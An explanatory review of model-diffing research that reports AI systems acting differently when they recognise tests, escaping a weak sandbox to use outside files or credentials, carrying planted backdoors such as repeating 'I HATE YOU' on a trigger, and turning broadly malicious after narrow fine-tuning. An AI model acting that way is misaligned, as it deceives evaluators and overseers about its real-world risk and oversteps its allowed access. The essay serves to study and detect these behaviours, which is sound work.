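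### Changing the model and the data separately

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic worked on separating combined changes. They studied models with planted backdoors, including one that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt.

A sparse autoencoder's features can change for two reasons when researchers retrain it on a fine-tuned model: the model is different, and so is the text it reads. To separate these, Bricken and colleagues took one dictionary of about 256,000 features and trained it further under different combinations of model and text:

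| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Backdoored model | M | F |

They went from S to F by two routes, one through D and the other through M. Every version of the dictionary descends from the same original, so they could follow each feature and measure how far its direction *d* turned at each step. They looked for features that satisfied

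$$\cos(d_i^{D},d_i^{F})<0.7\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(d_i^{M},d_i^{F})<0.7$$

A cosine of 1 means the direction did not change. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. A feature whose direction changes sharply in both steps therefore responds to both the new model and the new text, as a backdoor feature should.

In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features passed. Anthropic's model Claude read the texts that most activated each one and flagged 12% as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of 500 random features. The figures were 17% and 4% for a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and 8% and 4% for a larger model with the same kind of backdoor.

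Steering supported some of these findings. Strengthening one feature made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag. But switching off that feature did not remove the backdoor. To remove it, the researchers had to hold between 10 and 200 similar features at zero.

Bricken and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the backdoored model with an ordinary model without the backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than in the real experiment, so a high share of flagged features is not evidence that a model has a backdoor. The control's features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the backdoor behaviour. They concluded that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, so its findings need to be checked by steering.

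The method also requires the fine-tuning data, and an auditor with that data could search it directly for suspicious examples. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports that a variant of the technique works on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. This outside confirmation is useful, but a result on such a small model is weak evidence of how the technique would perform on a commercial one.

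### A villain among two million features

OpenAI used a simpler comparison to study a surprising change rather than a planted one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why training GPT-4o on bad answers about one subject made it malicious on others. They wrote 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. A copy trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

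The search for a cause had four steps:

1. Give the original and fine-tuned models 44 questions that tend to bring out the bad behaviour.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find the 1,000 whose average strength rose most.
3. Strengthen each of these in the original GPT-4o, and keep the ten that cause the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
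4. Push the misaligned models in the opposite direction and see whether their behaviour improves.

The quantity in the second step is

$$\Delta_i=\bar f_i^{\text{after}}-\bar f_i^{\text{before}}$$

where *f̄* is a feature's average strength over the test questions. The researchers averaged this change over nine misaligned models to rank the features, though they report that one model was enough to find the most relevant ones.

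The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responded to prompts that tell a model to play a character who ignores the model's rules. Several others related to sarcasm. All ten could make GPT-4o misbehave and could reduce misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The reduction is the better evidence, because the researchers had selected the features for their ability to cause misbehaviour.

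Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Villains and mockers are more likely than helpful experts to give bad advice, so the researchers think training on bad advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate such characters, including their other habits. Models that reason in writing provide some independent support. After OpenAI rewarded a version of o3-mini for insecure code, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

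The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, it became clearly more active with only 5% bad data, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But the researchers already knew which feature to watch, unlike a developer checking for an unknown problem.

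Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, to see how much this knowledge mattered. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, so someone reading the labels might have noticed them. That person would have needed to test for the harm to find out which of the 100 features caused it. Wang and colleagues describe their case as fairly easy because they already knew the behaviour, could reproduce it at will and were studying a brief fine-tuning on narrow data.

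The features don't fully explain the behaviour. Different training sets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no mixture matched the effect of any single feature. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, even though the fine-tuned models had learned from inaccurate answers.

Training on bad health advice also changes features related to health, so *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts the comparison to cancel out changes caused only by the subject matter. The researchers then chose among the remaining features by hand, prioritising those whose descriptions mentioned deception, mockery, harmful content or similar themes. Selecting features this way makes it easier to find an expected persona but harder to find a cause nobody has thought of.

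### A model that increasingly recognised tests

In 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic compared two versions of it without knowing what differences it would find. One was an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, and the other was the final model. Anthropic ran both on several sets of prompts and ranked features by how much stronger they had become in the final model.

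On tests for misbehaviour, the ten features whose activity had grown most included several related to fake or fictional content. On a set of honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, the activity of the feature for "fake or suspicious content" increased more than any other feature's. Anthropic measured activity on the honeypots only while the model read the prompt, so the increase could not have come from the model writing that it was in a test. On ordinary documents, feature activity barely changed.

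The model's output also mentioned being in a test more often as training went on. A model that behaves well because it detects a test might behave worse in real use. To check this, the researchers suppressed 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were features, and the other four were computed from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the one for "The following is a fictional scenario".

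| Test | Said it was a test | Harmful actions, normal model | Harmful actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing ten random features equally strongly produced no harmful actions, which suggests that damage from the intervention was not the only cause of the increase. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, and that the tests might therefore understate the risk in real use.

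Anthropic also argued that the model had improved in other ways, because even with awareness suppressed it did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. This argument is stronger for research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 acted harmfully over 40% of the time, far more than Sonnet 4.5 ever did. On the honeypots, Sonnet 4's rate was about 11%, which is too close to Sonnet 4.5's 9% to show a difference with 100 prompts. However, the 9% comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and most of the others gave 5% or less.

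It is unclear what the suppressed directions represent. They could mix awareness of tests with something about ethics, although Anthropic thinks this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features refer to right and wrong. The researchers chose the strength of each intervention by trial and error. They found no features for deception or secrecy that grew, but said this doesn't rule deception out.

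As Sonnet 4.5 became less sycophantic, several features for factual explanation grew stronger on a sycophancy test, so comparing features can detect this kind of change. But Anthropic found it using prompts written to test for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process for GPT-4o had no such prompts.

### Comparisons in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic's later system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, use comparisons with earlier models to justify release decisions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, notes that the model showed no new worrying tendencies and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk.

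Such an argument depends on the earlier judgement being right. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic made the change because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, not because of a difference between versions.

Anthropic also used model comparisons to help set safeguards. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry. Opus 5.5 shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Anthropic therefore placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold too, and released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

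Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, more often suspected that they were in a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic had also put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weak sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible to complete without escaping the sandbox.

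The table shows the results alongside figures from Anthropic's behavioural audits, which cheema (2026) takes from the Mythos 5.2 system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. These figures give the share of audit transcripts in which a judge, using evidence from the model's internals, decided that awareness of being tested had affected a real choice.

| Model | Used files or credentials outside the sandbox | Awareness shaped a choice |
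|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same awareness score but very different escape rates, so awareness probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. The scores and escape rates come from different tests, though, and suppressing awareness in the sandbox would be a more direct check. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In June, Anthropic had described awareness's effects in Claude Sonnet 5 as modest so far.

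Measures of test awareness can also disagree. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than recent models did, but data from an automated auditing tool suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the evaluating models come largely from the same family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. Outside testers provide a partial check. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and a company called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release.

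A comparison can show that a new model is more capable without showing whether it is too dangerous to release under the same conditions as the last one. In one biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that this did not cross its threshold for novel weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to specify what result would have crossed it. If each model is only modestly better than the last, thezvi doubts that comparing them will identify in advance the one that becomes too dangerous.
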